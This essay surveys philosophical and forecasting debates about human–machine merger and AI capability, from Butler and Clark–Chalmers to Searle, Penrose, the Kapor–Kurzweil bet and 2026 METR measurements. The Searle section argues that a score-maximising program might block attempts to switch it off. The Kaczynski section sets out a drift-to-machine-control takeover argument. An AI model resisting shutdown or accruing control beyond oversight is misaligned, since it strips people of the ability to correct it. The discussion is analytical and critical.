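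The insect comparison also understates what people do, because a bee does not design the flower it visits. Vaccari and Barnet point out that machines cannot design or produce themselves, and that the information needed to build one is outside it, in people, documents and other equipment. They describe how the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge entered the features of his collection of more than 500 cornets (brass instruments) into the program he used to work out the family trees of trilobites. The lines of descent came out hopelessly tangled because makers had copied good ideas from other branches and revived old designs, which animals cannot do.

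Machines need people even more than De Landa's image suggests. A flower carries its own genes and needs the bee only to move pollen, but people also hold the machine's equivalent of genes. That makes it harder to see machines as an independent species, at least for now. De Landa also limited his claim to the present, saying in Mondo 2000's *De Landa Destratified* (1992) that the machines did not happen to have reproductive organs "right now".

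The time limit matters because of an argument the novelist Samuel Butler made in 1863. Butler expected machines to rule people but treat them well, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would still depend on people for fuel, repairs and offspring. He then considered what might happen if machines learned to reproduce by themselves. His reason for expecting good treatment holds only while machines need people, so it would not apply to Moravec's self-copying factories in the asteroids.

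### Dyson's network

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from Butler's essay, the historian George Dyson (1997) extended the argument to computer networks. Sasaki (2009) quotes his claim that whatever people do to make networks easier to operate also makes it easier for the networks "to operate human beings". Dyson thought that the partnership worked through rewards, with telecommunication so useful that people were eager to share their world with machines, and that communication among the machines themselves was growing far more than conversation among people.

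Dyson's history gives an example of people looking after a computer. In the summer of 1951, scientists from Los Alamos ran a calculation for a thermonuclear weapon on John von Neumann's new machine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It ran around the clock for about 60 days, with only about half a dozen detected errors. The engineers worked in teams so that someone was always there, but apart from running tests a few times a day, they had little to do. One of them, Julian Bigelow, recalled, "So it had come alive."

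Two years later the mathematician Nils Barricelli used the same computer to see whether numbers could evolve. He filled a ring of 512 cells with numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards. Simple rules determined where each number would move or copy itself in the next generation. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers formed that could reproduce together and repair themselves after he deleted some of their digits. Parasites also appeared. They reproduced so fast that they stopped evolution, and Barricelli had to change the rules to hold them back.

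Dyson used the experiment to argue that complex life, whether natural or artificial, arises when simpler things join together. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because Barricelli's rules made cooperation compulsory by letting a number reproduce only when different numbers were present. He also found that most successful new varieties came from crossing and few from mutation. His rules determined this result less directly, but it concerned numbers in a computer's memory and offers little evidence about how people and networks might combine.

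Dyson's larger claim was that a global intelligence was emerging. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, summarised Dyson's reasoning that intelligence is always collective, as when it emerges from unintelligent neurons, and so may also emerge from people connected to one another and to their machines. Salon (1997) objected that it was never clear how routers, fast telephone lines and torrents of data add up to a new intelligent species. The objection is fair, because connected neurons produce a mind but many other connected things, such as a power grid, do not, so connection alone can't be enough.

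The remark about networks operating people can be true without a global mind, and it is the more useful part of the argument. A network can change what people do by rewarding some actions and not others. But a company or government usually chooses the rewards, so in many cases people would be operating other people through the machines. Poster's worry about corporations therefore seems better founded than Dyson's worry about networks.

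### Otto's notebook

None of these writers had a precise account of what would make a machine part of a person. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) tried to give one. Andy Clark believed the central thesis more strongly than Chalmers did, and they explain in a footnote that this is why his name comes first.

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time needed to choose the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it helps them think. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of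 the player's thinking. If so, Clark and Chalmers asked why the same work should not count when the equipment is outside the skull.

"The Extended Mind," a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argued that if something outside the head does a job that everyone would call thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the thinking. Philosophers now call this the parity principle. The paper added that much of what goes on in the brain is unconscious, so lacking experiences does not rule out a notebook or a screen.

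Clark and Chalmers went on to argue that beliefs, like thinking, can be partly outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, so that he can write down what he learns and look it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street.

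Everyone would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They rejected the alternative explanation, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook and learned the rest when he looked. They thought this took "one step too many", just as it would to explain Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagined a twin, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who had written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there instead. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and Chalmers concluded that at least part of the belief was in the notebook.

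They did not think every tool qualified. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were unsure about the last condition, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. They were fairly strict about the others, and thought the Internet of 1998 would probably fail unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them, though some files on a person's own computer might pass. Because the conditions are mostly about the user's habits, the same website could be part of one person's mind and not another's, and more of it could become part of people's minds if they used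 it differently.

Clark and Chalmers also argued that several differences between Otto and Inga were minor. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, or she could drink too much. Otto retrieves information slowly, but a woman with an unusually slow memory would still have beliefs. Otto has to read the address, while Inga simply recalls it. But the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories as text in front of its eyes, and Clark and Chalmers thought it would be odd to deny that they are memories for that reason.

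Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs, then Otto extends into it, and interfering with it could be as serious as interfering with his person. This would complicate Moravec's surgery, because a surgeon who copied Otto's brain perfectly but threw away the notebook would not have preserved all of Otto.

### Causing thought and being part of it

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that connecting a thing to something that thinks does not make it think. In a later abstract, reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), Aizawa describes the mistake as inferring that because the body or the environment influences a process of thought, that influence is itself a process of thought. Critics call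 this the coupling-constitution fallacy.

Some of what Clark and Chalmers wrote is open to the charge. They noted that if someone took away the external part of the system, the person would perform worse, just as if part of the brain were missing. But a patient whose pacemaker fails will also perform worse on mental tasks, even though the pacemaker only keeps the patient able to think and does none of the thinking. A drop in performance therefore cannot show that the missing part was doing some of the thinking.

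The argument about Otto is stronger because it does not rest on the connection alone. Clark and Chalmers claimed that the notebook does the same job as a memory, which nobody would say of a pencil or a pacemaker. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. They think it leaves open when thinking spreads across a whole system, and propose that this happens only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. Otto might pass that test if he takes responsibility for what he has written, but a search engine and its user probably would not, because only the user takes any responsibility.

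The remaining disagreement is over how closely the notebook has to resemble a memory. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, she may immediately realise that her favourite café is no longer on the way. Otto's notebook will still contain the old directions to the café unless he thinks to check them. A person's beliefs normally affect one another without being looked up, and that seems at least as important to believing as being available on demand. Clark and Chalmers could call this a shallow difference, since human memory is full of outdated information too. Even so, the notebook looks more like a good record of Otto's beliefs than a part of his mind, though a tool that updated itself as he learned would be a harder case.

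Both sides of the debate agree that the skull is not, in principle, a barrier to thinking. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept that thinking could extend beyond the brain and body, and say only that nobody has shown that it does so now. Clark defended the stronger view in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), arguing that minds like ours can extend into the world without any radically new technology. If both sides are right about the skull, people could merge with machines without surgery, depending on how the outside tool works.

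### Kaczynski's drift argument

The pessimistic version of codependence appears in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. The Washington Post (1995) printed it that September, and it contains the passage that later disturbed Joy. Joy called the bombings murderous but thought that labelling their author a Luddite did not dispose of his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

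1. Suppose that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people.
2. As society grows more complex, people will let machines make more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions turn out better.
3. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running will be too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. By then people will depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
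5. The machines will therefore be in effective control, although nobody meant to give them power and they never tried to take it.

The argument doesn't require machines to be hostile or conscious, or people to be foolish, since each decision to rely on a machine may be sensible. Joy compared the process to the overuse of antibiotics, which had produced bacteria that the drugs could no longer kill. Machines also need not be as capable as Kaczynski assumed. People could drift into dependence on them if they were better only at the decisions that keep food, money and electricity moving, even if they were bad at everything else.

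The last step in Kaczynski's argument, from dependence to loss of control, is the weakest. People who cannot make a decision themselves may still control who makes it. Few patients could perform their own surgery, but they can choose another surgeon, and other doctors can check the results. A city that cannot switch off its power grid can still replace the company that runs it. Dependence becomes a loss of control only when people can no longer compare the results or change the supplier. Kaczynski did not show that this would happen, though it would become more likely if only other machines were competent to check the results.

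His partial answer was that modern technology is a single system. His manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), holds that people cannot get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. If that were true, replacing one dangerous machine would be no use. But the claim is too strong, since the United States gave up biological weapons and kept its hospitals, and opposition to nuclear power slowed that industry without stopping the others.

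Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control. He thought a tiny elite would then run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. It might exterminate everybody else if it was ruthless, or look after them and give them hobbies if it was kind, in which case they would have "been reduced to the status of domestic animals". Butler had presented much the same life under machine rule as a comfort. Kaczynski gave little reason why an elite must have control beyond saying that it already did, and he did not consider that voters or courts might share it. His concern is still reasonable, because workers who are no longer needed lose the power to strike.

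His remedy was to destroy industrial society before the dependence was complete, but his own argument counts against this. If switching off the machines would be suicidal for people who rely on them, destroying industrial society in 1995 would already have been deadly for the billions who relied on industrial farming and medicine. He expected the survivors to live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters. Someone who accepts that drifting into dependence is dangerous has better options, such as keeping people trained to do the work and refusing to automate decisions that nobody can check or reverse.

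Joy took the ideas and passages that disturbed him to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer. Responding to Kurzweil's picture of people merging with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kaczynski would have agreed with both points. He argued that people lose control because each change is small enough to get used to.

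## The sceptics' case against the predictions

Most of the forecasts, hopeful or fearful, assumed that a computer could eventually do whatever a human brain does. Some sceptics denied this. Others accepted it but denied that such a computer would have a mind. The second objection would undermine the hopes for merger but may not reduce the fears about machines.

In his 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, Roger Penrose described three positions he considered reasonable and complained that Moravec had treated one of them as if nobody disputed it. The table shows what follows from each position.

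| Position | Could a computer do whatever a person does? | Would it be conscious? | Mind uploading | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Kurzweil: thinking is computation | Yes | Yes | The patient might survive | Computers eventually become our masters |
| Searle: a computer could imitate a brain without having a mind | Yes, in principle | No | The patient dies and an imitation carries on | Machines that feel nothing could rule |
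| Penrose: the brain does something that no present kind of computer can | No | No | The copy does not even behave like the patient | Computers stay subservient |

### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) disputed enthusiasts' claim that programs written by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man is served a hamburger burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he did not eat it, although this is not stated in the story.

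Searle imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives include a story and questions about it, or that the ones he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer would do if the rules were its program, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

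The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

Kurzweil and Moravec both used the systems reply in 1999, after Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," Kurzweil wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) estimated that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that any understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the man's mountain of paper, not in his head.

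Searle's critics were right that the man in the Chinese room might not be able to tell whether the system understands Chinese. A program he had memorised might answer questions that he could not, so his own failure to understand is little evidence about the program. But this shows only that the system could understand, and Searle wanted a reason, other than its correct answers, to think that it did. Moravec suggested that a machine able to attribute beliefs and feelings to others could also attribute them to itself, and so acquire an inner life. That would explain why a robot claimed to have feelings, but it would not show that the robot had them.

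Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had also objected that, if minds are patterns under some interpretation, someone with a clever enough interpretation could find a mind in the moving particles of a rock. Moravec accepted this, though he thought such minds would be too hard for anyone to detect or talk to. The concession weakens his case for uploading, because if a person's pattern may already exist in a rock, it is hard to see why anyone should have a robot surgeon copy it.

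### What Searle's objection would defeat

In his review of Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, Searle assumed that all the forecasts about computing power would come true, but objected to what Kurzweil inferred from them. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of a brain to be conscious.

If Searle is right, the patient does not survive as an uploaded mind, however well it imitates them. The software people who outnumber everyone else in Kurzweil's forecast for 2099 would have no experiences. Moravec's comforting idea that humanity lives on through its robot heirs would also be doubtful, at least if the robots' minds were only programs.

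The objection does not rule out every kind of merger. Kurzweil pointed out that cochlear implants already do the work of damaged tissue, and asked what would stop surgeons from replacing the whole brain a little at a time. Searle accepted that, in principle, artificial hardware could duplicate the brain's power to cause consciousness, perhaps with a different chemistry. But he noted that relying on such hardware means giving up Kurzweil's claim that "We will be software, not hardware". On Searle's view, someone who rebuilt their brain gradually, as Minsky proposed, might therefore survive if the new parts did more than compute.

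The objection does not limit what machines can do. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, although Searle argued that it did not know it was playing chess, or know anything else. He accepted that people can call such a machine more intelligent in a loose sense, because "it can produce better results". The dangers Vinge and Warwick feared require only this kind of intelligence. Penrose wrote in 1990 that if Searle's view was correct and people gave up their authority and their bodies anyway, "insentient robots" would rule the planet.

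Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill, but he argued that superintelligent computers would not rise up by themselves because they would have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). Häggström disputed this conclusion in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, and Searle's own examples count against it. Deep Blue blocked Kasparov's plans without wanting anything. A more capable program that chose its actions by their scores might likewise block attempts to switch it off, if staying on led to higher scores.

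Neither Searle nor Kurzweil proposed an experiment that could settle whether a computer is conscious. Searle admitted that he could not prove that his computer, or even his chair, was not conscious, and Kurzweil agreed that there is no objective test. Kurzweil predicted that people would come to accept machines' claims to be conscious. Surveys could check that prediction, but people could all accept the claims even if they were false.

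### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose made a more ambitious claim, that no computer could match human insight. His main argument uses a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system, F, can derive every truth of arithmetic that a mathematician is able to recognise.
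2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such system, a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from it, then F cannot prove G. G is therefore true.
4. The mathematician trusts F, because it captures her own reasoning, and so she can see that G is true.
5. She has now recognised a truth that F cannot derive, which contradicts the first step. So no formal system captures what she can do, and neither does any computer program.

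The standard reply is that the fourth step assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning establishes that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But a system that captured all her mathematical reasoning would be enormously complicated, and she might not recognise it as hers or be able to rule out a contradiction in it. Good logicians have trusted inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege trusted his own until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

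Penrose answered that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, so F should represent their best judgement. But correcting many errors does not prove that none are left. He tried again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Moravec (1995) writes in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* that Penrose summed up some 200 pages of the book's argument in a dialogue between a human called Albert Imperator and an advanced robot. The same difficulty applies, because a robot could be an excellent mathematician without being certain that its firmest beliefs were free of error. So either human insight is not computable, or people cannot be sure that their own reasoning is consistent, which is easy to believe.

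Penrose's conclusion could be true even if this argument fails. He pointed out that some mathematical procedures are precisely defined although no computer can carry them out, and he suspected that the physics of the brain might involve something similar. Kurzweil replied, in his case for the bet with Kapor, that there was no evidence of special quantum processes in neurons, and that engineers could use such processes too if they existed. Penrose had allowed for that second possibility by limiting his claim to computers built on principles "that we understand today".

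If Penrose is right, computers will not become ultraintelligent, Moravec's fourth generation of robots will not arrive, and an uploaded copy of a person will behave noticeably differently from the original. His objection would therefore rule out more of the predictions than Searle's. But someone could still engineer the plague Joy feared, and a government could still give a computer of modest ability control of its missiles.

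Penrose's view is partly testable. He expected that computers would "never be able to achieve genuine understanding, insight, or intelligence" and that people would go on supplying the guidance. Computers that regularly produced original mathematics with little guidance would be strong evidence against this. They would not refute his argument from Gödel, which allows that, for any particular theorem, some program can derive it. He could also say that the machines' insight was not "genuine", but the forecast would then be as hard to check as Searle's.

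Penrose had other objections to *Mind Children* that do not depend on Gödel. Moravec had based his forty-year estimate for human equivalence on a comparison of computer vision with the retina, scaled up to the whole brain. Penrose thought too little was known about the rest of the brain for this to carry much weight, although he conceded that the estimate was not absurd if thinking is computation. He also doubted that the patient's button in Moravec's surgery would be a reliable check, because the workings of the cortex are subtle and a patient might not notice the loss of a small part. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would be left to notice anything, and awareness could fade away without the patient reporting it.

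Moravec even hoped that future computers could resurrect the dead by running the equations of physics backwards. Penrose called this "a total misconception", because nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough. His objection is about the data, so it holds under any theory of consciousness.

### Lanier and bad software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) thought the forecasters had confused ideal computers with real ones. Like Joy, he thought computers might be a million times faster in about 30 years, but he saw no sign that programmers were getting much better at writing software. He called programs brittle because a small fault could bring down the whole thing. Each new program also had to work with old code written for another purpose.

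He gave his own laptop as an example. In 2000 it was much faster than the machine he had used ten years earlier, but he had to leave it running overnight to index his files, which had once taken about an hour. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. The example shows that faster hardware does not guarantee shorter waits, but it is not evidence that software had got worse, because the new program had far more to index.

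In *One Half of an Argument*, his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) invited him to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He wrote that $5,000 bought speech recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985, whereas by 2001 a $50 package recognised 100,000 words. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled every six years, and the price-performance of processors about every year.

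Those figures support much of Lanier's case. Over 30 years, five doublings would make programmers 32 times as productive, while 30 doublings would improve hardware about a billionfold. Kurzweil's better answer was that people could copy the brain's methods and use self-organising systems, such as neural networks, instead of writing an intelligent program line by line. The designers of such systems often cannot predict their behaviour. Lanier doubted that these systems would change enough, observing that germs adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

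Lanier's objection concerns timing and cost. Bad software would delay nearly everything that depends on clever software, including robots that design better robots and cheap ways to engineer a plague. He called it the best insurance the species has, but it would also make codependence worse. If hardware kept improving for another 20 or 30 years and software did not, he expected almost everyone alive to be busy looking after computers, on "a planet of helpdesks". That forecast is partly a joke, but it has a date, and his claim about software can be tested against what programs have since become able to do.

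Lanier also argued that a computer can seem intelligent because people have lowered their standards. His example was Americans who borrowed money they did not need because simple credit-rating programs would reward them for it. "We make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart," he wrote. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Lanier pointed out that the computer could pass because the judge had become less discerning. It is hard to check afterwards whether this has happened, but people can guard against it by setting the standard in advance.

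### Kapor's bet

In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each argued his side in *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity.

Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought these depended on storing and recalling facts. But in conversation, a judge could ask about anything in human experience. People have bodies and emotions, and they learn mostly from experience. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning they have never put it into words and perhaps could not. A computer that learned by reading scanned books, as Kurzweil proposed, would therefore miss this knowledge, and a smart judge could find the gap.

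Kapor's scepticism is easier to test than Searle's, because Kapor thought a machine's lack of experience would show in its answers, whereas Searle thought such a machine might still answer perfectly. The weakness in Kapor's argument is that the judge in a Turing test sees only text, so a computer would only need to know what people say about pain or the smell of rain. A person blind from birth can similarly talk sensibly about colour after a lifetime of hearing other people discuss it. Kapor was most likely to be right if the judge asked about experiences that nobody had written down.

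Kurzweil estimated that the brain can perform $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach this before 2020. He admitted that the software was the harder part, and expected scientists to learn the brain's methods by studying it region by region. Kapor replied that nobody knew whether processing information was all the brain did. Scientists had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected them to abandon the comparison with computers too.

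The bet does not depend on Kurzweil's route, since any machine that passes will do. The rules, in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, call for three human judges. Each interviews the computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to pass on two counts:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
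- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

The ranking partly answers Lanier's complaint. A lenient judge might call everyone human, but to pass, the computer would still have to rank above or level with real people. The rules also exclude people with implants or other machine help, so nobody can win by merging with the computer. Each session must include at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. A committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground would have to decide.

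The bet remains open in December 2026. Kurzweil can call for an early test if he raises the money, and a final session is due in 2029. A win for Kurzweil would refute Kapor's claim about tacit knowledge, but Searle could still say that the machine understood nothing. If Kapor won, Kurzweil's timetable for human equivalence would be wrong, but the dangers that worried Vinge and Joy would remain possible, because a machine could fail to pass as human and still be superb at designing weapons or better machines.

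## Did machines reach human ability when predicted?

Kapor and Kurzweil chose 2029 as the deadline for a machine that could talk like a person. Other forecasters set dates for a computer as fast as a brain, a robot that could clean a house, or a machine smarter than any human. Many of those dates had passed by December 2026. The predictions had mixed results, partly because a computer can match a brain's speed long before it can do a person's work.

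### How fast is a brain?

Moravec started from the retina because researchers understood it well enough to write programs that did similar work. The calculation in Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* has four steps:

1. The retina looks for edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, and each region makes about ten detections a second. That comes to 10 million detections a second.
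2. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's job therefore takes at least a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much.
4. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion ($10^{14}$) instructions a second.

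Scaling up by weight assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina, about 50,000 MIPS. Moravec (2000) called this a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He also estimated there that one detection takes a few hundred instructions, which would raise the total severalfold.

He had reached lower totals before. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates had changed over thirty years.

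| When | How he estimated the brain's speed | Operations a second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | In about ten years, given a few billion dollars and an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | The same | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories put in |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
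| 1990s, for *Robot* | The retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

He switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the requirement tenfold but barely changed the date, because he had also found that prices were falling faster than he had thought.

A tenfold error takes only 3.3 doublings to make up, or between three and seven years at the rates Moravec considered. The choice of rate has a larger effect. He thought a typical personal computer of 1999 was a million times too weak, a gap of about 20 doublings. By his account, the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Those rates would close the gap in 2039, 2029 and 2019 respectively. He wrote that "the present pace" would take 30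 or 40 years, although a doubling every year would take only 20. Because progress slowed, this inconsistency made his forecast more accurate.

One of his hardware forecasts came true years early. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed that speed by 2004.

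Readers still disagree about whether Moravec was predicting when machines would have human-level hardware or human-level intelligence. *Mind Children* contains the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which some critics take as a failed or failing prediction of human-level machines by 2028, but the surrounding discussion is about computing power. Elsewhere in the book he described a robot that would work alongside people "in half a century", or about 2038, with far better reasoning than a person and roughly human perception and movement. Moravec added to the confusion in his 2004 account, where he promised to explain his dates for "human level robotic intelligence" but mostly gave dates for hardware. The fairest reading is that he expected the hardware by about 2030 and the robots about ten years later.

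### What $1,000 buys

Moravec's forecast of brain-scale hardware for $1,000 by about 2030 looks close to right. In early 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5080, at $999, not including the computer it needs to run. By the company's specifications, the card performs about 56 trillion ordinary calculations a second, a little over half of Moravec's figure for the brain. It can also perform about 1,800 trillion of the much coarser calculations that many AI programs can use, 18 times his figure.

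The comparison is rough because Moravec counted the instructions in a vision program, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only on work that it can split into thousands of identical pieces. Vision is work of that kind, so the card suits his estimate better than it would suit most others.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a $4,000 computer would match the brain by 2019, performing $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,000 in 2019, enough to buy five of Nvidia's best consumer cards. Together they performed about 67 trillion ordinary calculations a second, roughly 1/300 of his target. The gap is smaller if lower-precision calculations are counted, but it remains. Even on the most generous count, the 2025 card falls short by a factor of 11, so Kurzweil's hardware forecast was wrong for 2019 and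 still unmet at that price years later.

Moravec also predicted in 2000 that 100 billion bits of working memory, about 12 gigabytes, would be standard in computers within five years. An ordinary computer in 2005 had a gigabyte or less.

### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge's abstract allowed thirty years for the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that period ended in 2023. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A system that usually fails at longer tasks is not superhuman in Vinge's sense, so the forecast in his abstract missed. The argument that the main techniques existed by 2023 and only needed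 developing is a weak defence, because it would excuse almost any forecast.

The body of Vinge's essay allowed until 2030 for his prediction to come true. He also said that hardware improvement levelling off in the early 2000s would count against it. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but the cause was heat, not the difficulty of automating chip design that he had in mind. Manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by putting more processors on each chip.

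By November 2026 METR's longest time horizon for a public model was up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

Specialists have had trouble forecasting this even a few months ahead. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, and by March she thought her guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure was close to her original guess after all, though METR had changed the tasks. The measurements are also uncertain, with METR giving a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour model.

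In mathematics, machines went beyond what any person had managed. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. In the same month Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the question whether P equals NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

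These results are strong evidence against Penrose's expectation that computers would never achieve real insight and that people would keep supplying the guidance. His best defence is that people posed all three problems, and choosing a problem worth solving is also part of mathematics.

The models of 2026 were still weak at judgment of that kind. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers automatically in those fields, so developers can reward a model for each correct answer and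 train it on millions of attempts. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

Ordinary work inside AI companies is also harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared such internal figures with extrapolations from test scores. The extrapolated length of the tasks that a system completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google.

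A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. At METR's rate, models would reach it in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. If real work lags by a factor of 33, five more doublings would be needed, which moves the date to the spring of 2030, still just within Vinge's limit. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the extrapolations, and at that slower rate the date would fall after 2030. A machine that could do a year of a programmer's work would also not necessarily be superhuman.

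Vinge and Good had both expected machines to speed up their own improvement, and there was some evidence of this by late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

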